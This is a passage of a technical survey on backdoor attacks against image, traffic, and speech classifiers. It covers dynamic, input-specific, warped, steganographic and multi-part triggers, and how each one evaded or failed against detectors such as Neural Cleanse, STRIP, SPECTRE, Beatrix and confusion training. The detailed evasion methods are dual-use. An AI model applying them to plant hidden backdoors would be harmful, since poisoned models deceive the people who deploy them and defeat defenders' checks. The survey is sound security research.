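1. The classifier labels a batch of clean images, which gives a clean loss φ_c.
2. The generator turns a batch of random numbers into patterns, and the program stamps these on images at random allowed places.
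3. The classifier labels the stamped images, which gives a backdoor loss φ_bd, small when the answers match the target label.
4. The program adjusts the classifier to reduce φ_c + φ_bd and the generator to reduce φ_bd.

The generator thus learns to produce patterns that the classifier learns easily. But φ_bd doesn't reward variety, and on MNIST the generator produced nearly the same pattern every time. Salem and colleagues got varied patterns by adding a dropout layer, which randomly sets some values to zero, and the success rate stayed at 100%. With several target labels, BaN also needs a separate region for each label.

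The *conditional* version, c-BaN, removes this restriction. Its generator takes the target label as input along with the random numbers, so it can learn a different family of patterns for each label. The pattern then determines which label the classifier gives, so a trigger for any label can appear in any of the allowed places.

All three methods had success rates of about 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, even when every label was a target. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, which Salem and colleagues sorted into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth. With every label as a target, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 92.0% and 92.1%, compared with 92.4% for a clean model. On MNIST, it was within one percentage point of the clean model's 99%.

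The main tests limited the square to four places, so its placement was less random than the name suggests. c-BaN worked equally well with eight and sixteen places, but when Salem and colleagues let the square appear anywhere, both clean accuracy and the success rate dropped significantly.

The attack also required a lot of poisoned data. On MNIST, c-BaN needed 30% poisoned data to reach a 100% success rate, and the success rate fell with less. About 10% was enough when Salem and colleagues trained the generator in advance on CIFAR-10 and used its squares to poison MNIST. Chen and colleagues' blended trigger had needed only about 0.02%.

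### What the detectors missed, and why

Neural Cleanse rated all of Salem and colleagues' models as clean on all three datasets, and ABS found no backdoor in the CIFAR-10 models. Salem and colleagues say this happened because the triggers were not fixed and because every label had a backdoor. Their tests cannot separate the two causes, because they ran both detectors only on models in which every label was a target.

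The number of backdoored labels alone could explain the Neural Cleanse result, since the anomaly index needs most labels to be clean. A random backdoor for a single label might be much easier to find. Any square of noise in an allowed place works on every image, so a small universal pattern exists and trigger inversion only has to find one, as it had already done for Wang and colleagues' nine white squares. The number of backdoored labels may also have affected ABS, which subtracts a neuron's second-largest effect on a label from its largest. A neuron that responds to noisy squares in general could raise the outputs for several labels at once and so get a low score.

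Salem and colleagues tested STRIP only on c-BaN. They halved the strength of the patterns during training so that STRIP's blending would disturb them more, and on MNIST they moved the squares to the middle of the image, where the digits overlap them. The entropy of triggered and clean images then overlapped, but only for some target labels. The weaker pattern probably explains this better than the squares' movement does. A c-BaN square does not depend on the image beneath it, so blending in another image does not make it invalid, and a strong square should still control the output. An attacker could also submit the same image repeatedly with new squares until one passed STRIP.

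Another detector, MNTD, had more success. It is a classifier that a defender trains on many clean and backdoored models so that it can score an unknown one. At the default threshold, between 74% and 98% of the 50 trained detectors flagged models with the three new attacks, although the average scores for these attacks were only 0.54 to 3.05, compared with 67.08 for models with fixed triggers. Salem and colleagues reduced this share to 2% for c-BaN by adding a similar detector to the training loss, which requires the attacker to know what the defender will use.

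Variation did protect these triggers against simple changes to the image. Mirroring had cut the success rate of fixed BadNets triggers to about 1%, but it left c-BaN at 88.6% and the random backdoor at 93.4%. Februus, which finds the most influential region of an image and paints over it, cut the success rate of a fixed trigger to 0.25% but lowered the new attacks' rates only to between 72% and 81.7%.

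### Triggers that fit one image

A random or learned square works on any image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, wanted triggers that work on one image only. Their generator g takes the image itself as its input and returns a trigger g(x). They set two conditions for any two different images x and x′. First, different images must get clearly different triggers:

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ > ε

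for some ε above zero. Second, a trigger made for x′ must not work on x, so

f(B(x, g(x′))) = y

where B stamps the trigger on the image and y is the true label of x.

Nguyen and Tran train the classifier and the generator together. For each training image, the program picks one of three modes at random:

| Mode | What the classifier sees | Label it has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The image | True label |
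| Attack | The image with its own trigger | Target label |
| Cross-trigger | The image with another image's trigger | True label |

The classifier cannot satisfy the last two rows by detecting that a trigger is present. It has to check whether the trigger belongs to the image. A diversity loss keeps the generator from giving every image the same pattern:

L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The L_div term becomes very large when two different images receive nearly identical triggers. The total loss is the classification loss over the three modes plus a weighted L_div.

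The results below are for test images, in per cent. Cross-trigger accuracy is the share of images that still get their true label when they carry another image's trigger.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Cross-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| German traffic signs | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |

The generator had not been trained on these images, so the classifier had learned a general rule for matching triggers to images. The matching was imperfect, and on CIFAR-10 a trigger made for another image lowered accuracy by 6.5 points.

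Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all three models, giving each an anomaly index below 2. Each model had only one infected label, so the number of labels cannot explain the miss this time. Inversion failed because cross-trigger mode trains the classifier to ignore patterns made for other images, which leaves no small universal pattern to find.

Nguyen and Tran confirmed this by removing cross-trigger mode but keeping the diversity loss. The attack's success rate stayed the same, but cross-trigger accuracy fell to about 10%. This is the accuracy expected if any trigger sends any image to the target label, since a tenth of CIFAR-10 images have that label. Neural Cleanse then easily caught the model, with an index of 9.43. The diversity loss had pushed the generator to make different triggers for different images, but this did not prevent detection when each trigger also worked on other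 images. For the same reason, Salem and colleagues' squares probably would not escape detection with a single target label.

With only the diversity loss removed, the generator gave every image the same pattern, so the same input had to get different labels in attack mode and cross-trigger mode. Training failed, and accuracy stayed at 10% in all three modes.

STRIP also missed the attack because blending changes the picture that the trigger has to match. The entropies of triggered and clean inputs covered a similar range on all three datasets.

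Blurring did not have this effect. The strongest blur that Nguyen and Tran tried on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy to 35.24%, but the attack success rate was still 99.67%. Blurring alters the image and the trigger together, so the match between them may remain. The model may also give many blurred images the target label whether or not they carry a trigger, which would inflate the success rate.

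Salem and colleagues point out that the input-aware trigger is less practical because its pixels are scattered across the image, whereas an attacker can print a small square and stick it on an object.

### Warped images and hidden messages

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) used a slight warp of the image as the trigger. The attacker draws small random shifts for a coarse grid of points, smooths them over the whole image, and uses the resulting warp for every image. The attack success rate was between 98.78% and 99.86% on four datasets, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.15%.

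People found the warp hard to see. Nguyen and Tran explained each of five attacks to 40 people and asked them to tell genuine traffic signs from altered ones. The participants were wrong on 28% of images for WaNet and on at most 7.7% for any of the older attacks. Nguyen and Tran also photographed 50 warped images on a screen, and 96% still activated the backdoor.

Training on warped images alone was not enough to evade Neural Cleanse. The network responded to tiny pixel-level traces of the warping, and inversion found a small scatter of points that imitated them. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a *noise mode*, which also trains the network on images with other, random warps and their correct labels, so that it has to learn the one chosen warp. Neural Cleanse then no longer found an unusually small pattern. STRIP also failed, because blending in a second image disrupts the slight distortion.

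Nguyen and Tran also tried spectral signatures on 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images, and the two groups' scores overlapped completely. They suggest that detectors can find older backdoors through a few strongly active neurons, and that WaNet does not rely on such neurons.

The other invisible attack uses steganography, the practice of hiding messages in images. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, trained one network to hide a short text in a picture as noise and a second network to read it back. The attacker hides the same text in every poisoned image, but the noise differs because the first network fits it to each picture. With 10% of the data poisoned, the success rate was 99.5% on a 200-class part of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 100% on photographs of 100 people. With 2% poisoned, it was still above 95%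 on both.

Li, Li and colleagues argue that current detectors all rely on the trigger being the same for every image, and that their attack escapes because its trigger differs from image to image. They compared it with BadNets and a blended trigger. Neural Cleanse gave their attack a lower anomaly index and recovered only meaningless patterns from it, and STRIP measured higher entropy. Spectral signatures gave unexpectedly high outlier scores to clean images.

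One experiment by Li, Li and colleagues complicates the explanation. They added the noise made for one test image to another. On ImageNet the success rate fell to 23.3%, so those triggers were mostly input-specific, but on faces it was still 98.1%. They suggest the noise carries over because faces closely resemble one another. Because a trigger made for one face worked on nearly every other face, Neural Cleanse cannot have missed the face triggers for lack of a universal pattern. More likely the pattern was too large, since the noise covers the whole image. STRIP's blending may obscure such noise.

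### Networks that ignore position anyway

The attacks described so far make the trigger work in several places by poisoning images with the trigger in each place. In *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) asked whether the model's architecture could make the trigger work in several places instead. They considered the 30% poisoning rate used by Salem and colleagues unrealistic.

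A convolutional layer slides the same small filters over the whole input. If a trigger moves, the response of the filter that detects it moves by the same amount. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position, so it learns to react only where the trigger appeared in training. Global average pooling replaces each filter's map of responses a(i, j), which is H positions high and W wide, with a single average:

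pooled value = (1/HW) Σ a(i, j)

Apart from edge effects, this average is the same wherever the trigger is. A network with such a layer should therefore respond to a trigger in any position after training with it in only one, without extra poisoned data.

Koffas and colleagues trained pairs of networks, one with the average pooling layer and one without, and tested the trigger in positions where it had not appeared in training. They ran each experiment ten times. Pooling had the predicted effect in the larger of two sound classifiers. For film reviews, it made a trigger phrase almost equally effective at the beginning, middle and end in two of three architectures. But the trigger's success rate in those two did not exceed 65%, or 85% when they let the network overfit, because a short phrase has only a limited effect on an average over the whole text. In the third architecture, position made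 no difference even without average pooling, because the network already kept only the strongest response to each type of phrase.

Global average pooling did not make backdoors position-independent for images. With 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the success rate was at least 90% when the trigger stayed in its place and at most 33% when it moved, and adding more poisoned images hardly helped. This agrees with the earlier results on moved triggers. One of Li, Zhai and colleagues' two networks was a ResNet, which normally ends in global average pooling, and mirroring still reduced the success rate of BadNets to 0.8% on it. Pooling can also make the attack fail when the trigger stays in its original position, as happened in the smaller sound classifier trained on thirty words. Koffas and colleagues conclude that pooling produces a position-independent backdoor only very rarely, since the network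 must be large enough to learn the trigger but must not generalise so well that it disregards a few poisoned examples.

### What the attacker has to control

The attacks differ in whether the attacker must control the training or only some of the data. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) calls the first case outsourced training and considers the attacker more powerful there.

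| Attack | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Fixed trigger with random transformations | Data only, since the attacker can transform the poisoned images beforehand |
| Random backdoor | Data only |
| BaN and c-BaN | The training run, or data only if the attacker has already trained the generator on another model |
| Input-aware trigger | The training run, because the generator and classifier learn together |
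| WaNet | The training run, as published |
| Hidden message | Data only; the user trains the classifier in the ordinary way |

WaNet is a borderline case because Nguyen and Tran assume the attacker fully controls training, but their procedure only changes the training images and labels. A data supplier could in principle submit images with the chosen warp under the target label and images with random warps under their correct labels. This attacker would have to alter far more images than just the poisoned ones, and could not adjust anything if training went badly.

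Who controls training also matters for detection, because spectral signatures and activation clustering need the poisoned dataset. In the data-only attacks the user has that dataset, and with 10% or 30% of the images poisoned, both methods have plenty of examples to detect if the poisoned and clean images separate at all.

### Later detectors

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, looked for a difference between the activations of clean and triggered inputs that remains when the trigger changes with every image. Older methods mostly compare average activations or assume that activations follow a normal distribution. Dynamic triggers bring the two averages closer together, and a statistical test showed that about 60% of the features were not normally distributed.

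Beatrix compares how features occur together. Let aᵢ be the list of one feature's activations at all positions in a layer. The Gram matrix contains, for each pair of features i and j, the sum of their products,

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ·aⱼₖ

where k runs over the positions. An invented example shows what this adds. Suppose that on a clean image two features both have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0). On a triggered image the first is unchanged and the second is (0, 1, 0, 1). The average of each feature is 0.5 in both cases, so a comparison of averages finds nothing. But Gᵢⱼ is 2 for the clean image and 0 for the triggered one, because the features no longer occur in the same places.

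Ma and colleagues also use higher-order versions,

Gᵢⱼ(p) = (Σₖ aᵢₖᵖ·aⱼₖᵖ)^(1/p)

As p grows, the strongest joint activations count for more. The defender computes these matrices for clean images of each class and records what is normal. Beatrix then compares a new image's matrices with those of the class the model assigned to it, and a large deviation suggests a trigger. Beatrix identifies the infected class with another statistical test, which assumes no particular distribution.

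Beatrix reached an F1 score of 91.1% on dynamic backdoors, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. The F1 score combines the share of flagged inputs that are poisoned with the share of poisoned inputs that the detector flags, and it is high only if both are. Ma and colleagues focused on the input-aware and hidden-message attacks. They left out Salem and colleagues' methods because those triggers are not specific to one image and the code was not public. Beatrix needs access to the model's internal activations and a small set of clean images. It checks inputs as they arrive, so it can flag an infected class only after someone has used the trigger.

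*DeBackdoor* (2025) returns to searching the model for a trigger. It reports perfect detection of WaNet and of LIRA, another attack with a specialised training procedure. Detection works because training the network on the intended trigger also makes it sensitive to other patterns that work on any input. The detector can find one of these without recovering the attacker's own trigger.

Nguyen and Tran had seen the same effect in WaNet before they added noise mode, when Neural Cleanse found scattered points instead of a warp. Noise mode removed the patterns that Neural Cleanse could find, but it trains the network only against other warps, so other kinds of universal pattern could remain. Cross-trigger mode has the same gap, since it covers only patterns from the attacker's generator. By-products are a less reliable target for detectors than the trigger itself, because the attack works without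 them. An attacker who controls training and knows which patterns a detector searches for could try to remove those as well.

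## 2020 to 2023: triggers made of several parts

An attacker can also divide a trigger into parts, so that an owner who comes across one part sees nothing unusual. This works only if each part has little effect on its own, which ordinary poisoning does not achieve. If some poisoned images carry part A with the target label and others carry part B with the same label, the simplest rule for the network to learn is that either part is enough. Attackers have avoided this either by making each part so weak that only several together change the network's prediction, or by training the network on images that carry incomplete triggers but keep their true labels.

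### Weak triggers that add up

In 2020 Xue and colleagues proposed two attacks, One-to-N and N-to-One. In One-to-N, a single pattern leads to one of several target labels, depending on how strongly the attacker applies it. In N-to-One, N triggers share one target label, and the backdoor should activate only when all of them are present. Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, built a less visible version with three triggers, each a few bytes hidden in the red, green or blue channel of the image.

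They made three copies of each chosen training image, put a different trigger in each, and gave all three the target label. No training image carried all three triggers, and no image with a trigger kept its true label. The table gives the average success rates in per cent. For TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, they used ten classes.

| Triggers present | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
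| Red only | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Green only | 24.2 | 22.8 |
| Blue only | 25.3 | 23.9 |
| All three | 90.2 | 89.5 |

In Xue and colleagues' three-trigger attack, a single trigger activated the backdoor on about a quarter of the images, although they conclude that one trigger cannot activate it. They did not report results for two of the three triggers together. In a version with only two triggers, the attack succeeded about 14% of the time with either trigger alone and 86.7% of the time with both.

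Their tests with more poison show that the all-of behaviour comes from the network learning each trigger only weakly. As they raised the poisoning rate from 1% to 5%, the success rate rose from 22.8% to 98.2% for the three triggers together and from 12.8% to 70.6% for a single trigger. At 3%, the rate they chose, three weak signals together were usually enough (80.6%), while a single trigger worked 39.4% of the time. (These tests used longer hidden data than those in the table.) With more poisoned training examples, one trigger was often enough, so the attacker must accept either a less reliable backdoor or more false activations.

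The same kind of training data would suit an attacker who wants any one of several triggers to activate the backdoor. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) describes an attack on N target labels at once, in which any one of a label's M triggers activates the backdoor for that label.

### Parts planted by different participants

In federated learning, several participants train a shared model. Each trains a copy on its own examples and sends the changed parameters to a server, which combines them into the next version of the model. The server never sees the examples, so it cannot look for poisoned ones. Earlier attackers who controlled several participants put the same trigger in each one's dataset. *DBA* (distributed backdoor attack; Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divided the trigger into local patterns and gave each malicious participant one of them. The attacker activates the backdoor with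 the whole trigger.

The survey *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) writes out what each malicious participant tries to achieve. Without the settings for the timing and scale of the updates, participant i chooses its parameters to maximise

Σ P[G(R(x, φᵢ)) = t] over its poisoned examples + Σ P[G(x) = y] over its clean examples

where G is the shared model after the next update, φᵢ is the participant's part of the trigger, R adds that part to the input x, t is the target label and y the true one. The first sum rewards the model for giving the target label to an input with one part. Nothing in the formula rewards it for ignoring an incomplete trigger. As in N-to-One, a part can therefore fail alone only because the model has learned it weakly, and the design does not guarantee all-of activation.

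Xie and colleagues had another aim, to make each participant's update less conspicuous. *DBA* reports that, on financial and image data, the distributed backdoor was substantially more persistent and harder to detect than one for which every malicious participant used the whole trigger.

*Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025) notes that dividing the trigger also dilutes the attack. Citing work by Sun and colleagues, it says the attacker needs more poisoned examples to keep the success rate high. Those extra examples can make the combined update look abnormal. For networks where participants exchange updates directly, without a central server, *DBA-DFL* (2025) found that success also varied with the attackers' positions, which they cannot choose, and proposes that they first map the network.

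### Ordinary objects as parts

In 2020, Lin and colleagues published a composite attack whose trigger combines features the model has already learned, such as two objects in one picture, so it needs no artificial pattern. The attacker uses a program to mix images of two classes and labels the results as a third. When Ma and colleagues reproduced the attack with the original code, a CIFAR-10 classifier learned to classify a mixture of an airplane and a car as a bird.

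Here the network learns the all-of rule from the clean data. The training set already contains thousands of airplanes labelled "airplane" and thousands of cars labelled "automobile", so a network that classified every airplane as "bird" would make many errors. N-to-One has no such examples. The attacker still has to make sure the network responds to the two objects and not to traces of the mixing, such as an unnatural edge between them.

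Trigger inversion should be harder here because a small universal pattern for "bird" would have to suggest both an airplane and a car. The detector ABS explicitly excludes combinations. Beatrix uses Gram matrices to compare how features occur together, so it is well suited to an attack that combines features of two known classes rarely seen together. Ma and colleagues report that it detected the attack, with an anomaly index above the threshold for "bird" and below it for all the other labels, though they tested only one combination on one dataset.

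Natural parts can also activate the backdoor by accident. If two objects each appear independently in 2% of pictures, both appear together in 0.04%, or 4 pictures in 10,000. But objects seldom occur independently. A picture taken at an airport, for example, may well show both an airplane and a car. To limit accidental activations, an attacker has to choose a combination that is rare in ordinary use but still easy to arrange.

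In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) backdoored a model that predicts the paths of nearby vehicles for a self-driving car. Their simplest trigger was another vehicle at a certain distance in front of or behind the target vehicle. Any driver in that position could set it off. The trigger was also hard to learn because the recorded traffic contained many vehicles in that position followed by normal driving. With 30% of the training data altered, the average prediction error on clean scenes rose from 3.5 to 3.9 metres.

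A braking manoeuvre at a random position was less likely than a position alone to occur by chance, but the model learned it poorly as a trigger. At the same 30%, the error on clean scenes rose to more than 5 metres. The model learned a combination of position and manoeuvre much better, and the attacker needs only one car to perform it. Here, combining two parts made the backdoor both easier to learn and harder to set off by accident.

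### Triggered images with correct labels

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, added the missing counterexamples deliberately. They wanted to evade detectors that look for separate groups in the network's activations, and they assumed that the attacker supplies data but does not control the training. Their method has three components:

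- The attacker adds a trigger to images from all classes but gives the target label to only some of them. The rest keep their true labels.
- Each poisoned image gets a weakened or incomplete trigger, and different images get different parts.
- When using the backdoor, the attacker applies a stronger trigger than any in the training data.

The attack has two versions, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. Adaptive-Blend takes a faint picture as large as the whole image, divides it into 16 pieces, and adds a random half of them to each poisoned image. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker applies all 16 pieces and makes them more opaque. Adaptive-Patch uses four small patches and adds one, usually semi-transparent, to each poisoned image. The attacker later applies two at full opacity.

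An invented example shows why this trains the network to require a fuller trigger. Suppose the network scores a picture of a frog 6 points higher for "frog" than for "horse", the target label, and each piece of the trigger adds the same amount to the "horse" score. With two labels, a lead of g points corresponds to odds of e^g to 1. Every poisoned frog picture has 8 of the 16 trigger pieces, and half of these pictures are labelled "horse" and half "frog". If the network cannot distinguish the two halves, its loss is smallest when it gives each label a probability of one half. That requires equal scores, so the 8 pieces must add exactly 6 points, or 0.75 each.

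Without the correctly labelled frogs, the network would learn to answer "horse" confidently at 8 pieces. If it gave "horse" a lead of 6 points, each piece would have to add 1.5. The probabilities of "horse" would then be:

| Pieces present | With correctly labelled frogs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 50% |
| 8 | 50% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 99.8% | Above 99.9% |

The correctly labelled frogs raise the threshold, so half a trigger is no longer enough but the full trigger still is. The attack now nearly requires every part to be present, but its success is still a matter of degree. Qi and colleagues measured similar behaviour in Adaptive-Patch. Two patches at full strength had a success rate of 97.5%, a pair with both patches weakened reached 59.7%, and one of the patches alone reached 25.6%. Since any suitable pair out of the four may work, this is more accurately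 a threshold than a requirement that every part be present.

### Why the activations move closer together

In the example, the trigger adds 6 points to a poisoned training image instead of 12. If activations shift in proportion, the poisoned images lie only half as far from the clean ones. Under the condition that Tran and colleagues proved for spectral signatures, halving the distance means that the attacker's share of the class must be four times as large for the guarantee to hold. Qi and colleagues relabelled only 150 images, about 3% of the target class, and at that share the condition requires a distance of about 14 standard deviations.

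A real network can also memorise which triggered images have which label. Qi and colleagues argue that it then has to use what each image shows as well as the trigger, because the labels are otherwise random. In an ordinary attack, the trigger alone determines the answer, so the network can treat poisoned images as a separate task. Here, the activations for a poisoned image of a frog should still contain much of what the network computes for frogs. Varying the trigger's parts also helps hide the poisoned images, because it scatters them in several directions and the spectral signatures method checks only one.

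Partial backdoors also use triggered images with correct labels, but an image's class determines whether it keeps its correct label, so the network can still learn a strong response to the trigger on the chosen classes. Qi and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, TaCT, with the four weak patches from Adaptive-Patch, and a detector still found at least 90% of the relabelled images. The trigger's signal apparently stays weak only if the images that keep their correct labels are chosen at random.

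### What clustering and spectral detectors missed

Qi and colleagues tested their attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Besides activation clustering and spectral signatures, they used two later detectors of the same family, SCAn and SPECTRE. SCAn is a statistical test for classes that contain two groups, and SPECTRE is a version of the spectral method based on robust statistics. In each case the attacker relabelled 150 images, or 0.3% of the training set. The last four columns give the share of these images that each detector removed. All figures are percentages.

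| Attack | Success rate before cleaning | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Blended trigger | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| Four patches without correctly labelled images | 100.0 | 62.7 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 94.7 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 |

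After cleaning with spectral signatures and retraining, Adaptive-Patch still had a success rate of 93.1% and Adaptive-Blend 62.0%. Before cleaning, the backdoored models' clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of a clean model's.

The zeros for activation clustering are weak evidence about the new design, because the method also missed every poisoned image in the ordinary blended attack. Qi and colleagues used relative size to decide which cluster to remove, although Chen and colleagues had found reclassification more reliable. SPECTRE's results are better evidence, because it removed nearly all the poison from the older attacks and almost none from the adaptive ones. The row with four patches shows that dividing the trigger was not enough by itself.

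Further tests measured the effect of each component of Adaptive-Blend. Without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the relabelled images, and the attack succeeded 9.1% of the time after retraining. With correctly labelled images but a single unchanging trigger, SPECTRE removed 28.0% of the relabelled images, but the attack succeeded only 52.1% of the time even before cleaning. The full method still succeeded 69.0% of the time after cleaning.

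The attacks evaded detection less completely in other tests. On German traffic signs, spectral signatures removed 74.4% of the relabelled images in Adaptive-Patch and 43.0% in Adaptive-Blend. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a larger classifier, the same method removed between 53% and 60%. SPECTRE removed none in these tests, but on traffic signs it also missed the ordinary blended attack completely.

### What the attacker gives up

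The correctly labelled images make the backdoor less reliable. With 50 of them, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 86.5% of the time, but SPECTRE removed 45.3% of the relabelled images. With 450, the success rate fell to 56.5%, and SPECTRE removed none of the relabelled images.

The attacker also has to relabel enough images for the attack to work without relabelling so many that detectors find it. With only 50 relabelled images, Adaptive-Blend had a success rate of 18.1%, compared with 69.7% for an ordinary blended trigger and 75.1% for Adaptive-Patch. With 1,000, both adaptive attacks worked, but the detectors began to find them because the network learned a strong response to the trigger, despite the other triggered images that kept their correct labels. An attacker who cannot test against the victim's model has to guess how many images to relabel.

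### Searching for a trigger that needs several parts

A defender who tests one part at a time may find nothing, but trigger inversion can search for all the parts at once. Neural Cleanse, for example, changes all pixels together, so it can produce one pattern containing two patches. Requiring all parts to be present makes the search harder because the complete pattern is larger, and because gradient descent has little guidance on how to begin if one part alone has no effect at all. In the attacks described here, the parts do have some effect on their own, which gives gradient descent some guidance.

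In Qi and colleagues' tests, repair with Neural Cleanse cut the success rate of Adaptive-Patch to 2.2%, close to the 1.7% for BadNets. After the same repair, Adaptive-Blend still succeeded 72.4% of the time and the ordinary blended trigger 87.5%. Spreading the trigger thinly over the whole image therefore protected the attack from inversion, whether or not the attacker had divided the trigger into pieces.

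The same consideration applies to N-to-One. Xue and colleagues report anomaly indices of 0.81 and 1.52 for their two models, below the detection threshold of 2, and present this as evidence that the attack resists Neural Cleanse. But their triggers are hidden data, which have no small visible pattern to recover. They did not run Neural Cleanse on a model with only one of these triggers, so it is unclear whether requiring all three made any difference.

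STRIP's detection rate depends on how strong the trigger is when the attacker uses it. When set to reject 10% of clean images, STRIP caught 99.0% of images with the strongest pair of patches and 35.0% of images with a weakened pair. It caught only 5.3% of images with one patch, but the attack mostly failed on those. The attacker can choose which of these triggers to use after the model has been trained.

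### Detection without separate groups

Some of the same researchers also proposed a detector that can find these attacks. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that defenders give away an advantage when they train a model normally and hope that poisoned images will stand out. The defender controls the training and can use it to make the poison visible. Their method, confusion training, spoils the network's ability to recognise ordinary images and then checks which training examples it still gets "right":

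1. Train a network on the suspect dataset in the ordinary way.
2. Continue training on batches from that dataset, together with batches from a small set of trusted clean images. Give the trusted images random wrong labels and change those labels at every step.
3. Discard the suspect examples with the highest loss, since these are mostly clean, and repeat the training on the rest.
4. Flag an example as poisoned if the final network still predicts the label it came with.

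At each step the training loss is

loss = [ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1)·ℓ(mislabelled trusted batch)] / λ

where λ is above 2, so the false labels count for more than the labels in the dataset. The network can no longer learn that horse-like shapes mean "horse". The trusted images do not carry the trigger, however, so nothing contradicts the link between the trigger and the target label. The constantly changing labels prevent the network from simply memorising the trusted images.

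The correctly labelled images do little to protect the attack here. In Adaptive-Patch on CIFAR-10, the attacker gives the target label to one third of the triggered images, and the rest keep their true labels, spread over ten classes. About 40% of triggered images therefore have the target label, and about 7% have each of the other labels. If the network can no longer use ordinary features, its most accurate prediction for any triggered image is the target label, and this picks out the relabelled ones.

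Qi and colleagues tested the method with 2,000 trusted images and ResNet18, a much larger network than the ResNet-20 used in the earlier tests. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images that each detector found, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Patch | 1.1 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 96.0 |
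| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 51.6 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| Traffic signs, Adaptive-Patch | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.2 |
| Traffic signs, Adaptive-Blend | 43.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.3 |

Confusion training wrongly flagged 1.6% to 3.5% of clean images in these tests. After retraining on the remaining data, neither attack succeeded more than 2.2% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE removed almost none of the poison with ResNet-20 but found most of it with the larger network, where Qi and colleagues show that poisoned and clean images separate much more clearly. SPECTRE also discarded 2.0% of clean images, up from 0.5% with ResNet-20, which may explain part of the improvement. The adaptive attacks do not hide poisoned activations in every network, so a defender could train a different model just for detection. SPECTRE's failure on traffic signs shows that this would not always help.

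Neural Cleanse did somewhat worse against Adaptive-Patch in the new tests. After repair, the attack's success rate averaged 33.8%, but it varied so widely that the method probably removed the backdoor in two runs and missed it entirely in the third.

Confusion training needs some trusted images. With only 250, it found 84.3% of the poisoned images in Adaptive-Patch and 92.7% in Adaptive-Blend, but wrongly flagged 17.2% and 21.4% of clean images. Even so, the retrained models had a clean accuracy of almost 92% and attack success rates of at most 2.1%. The method was stable with ResNet18 and the compact MobileNetV2, but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which are harder to train. It also still uses clustering to decide which classes to examine, though on a network that the defender has deliberately altered.

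Other researchers still rely on latent separability but measure it differently. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that backdoored models do differ from clean ones in latent separability, and that adaptive attacks defeat only the usual measures of it, clusters and distances. Their detector is meant to recognise the difference under such attacks. One of Qi and colleagues' tests on the adaptive attacks supports the premise. When they used the true poison labels to find the straight boundary that best divided the activations, the poisoned and clean groups had moved much closer together but still did not fully overlap.

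## 2022 to 2026: stacked and changing triggers in speech recognition

Attackers can hide triggers in sound as well as in images, because most speech recognisers turn a recording into something like an image first. A digital recording is a long list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of sound. A program cuts this list into short overlapping windows and works out how strong each frequency is in each window. The result is a spectrogram, a picture with time running across it and frequency running up it. The calculation is the short-time Fourier transform,

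S(η, α) = Σ x(n)·w(n − η)·e^(−2πj·nα/N)

where x(n) is the n-th number in the recording, w is a window that keeps only the numbers near time η, α is the frequency, N is the length of the window and j is the imaginary unit. The size of S is the strength, or amplitude, of that frequency. Its angle is the phase, the point that the sound wave has reached in its cycle. The picture usually shows only the amplitude, but a program needs both to turn a spectrogram back into sound. A clap appears as a narrow vertical stripe that moves sideways if the clap comes later, while an effect such as an echo changes the whole picture.

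### Sounds that work at any moment

In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021) added an ultrasonic trigger, which people cannot hear, to speech recordings. They found that an attacker needs to poison less than 1% of the data. *FlowMur* (2023), which describes a later attack, lists two weaknesses of the ultrasonic trigger. Many speech recognisers filter out very high frequencies, and the trigger has to come at a fixed point in the recording. An attacker who plays a sound in a room can rarely time it that precisely.

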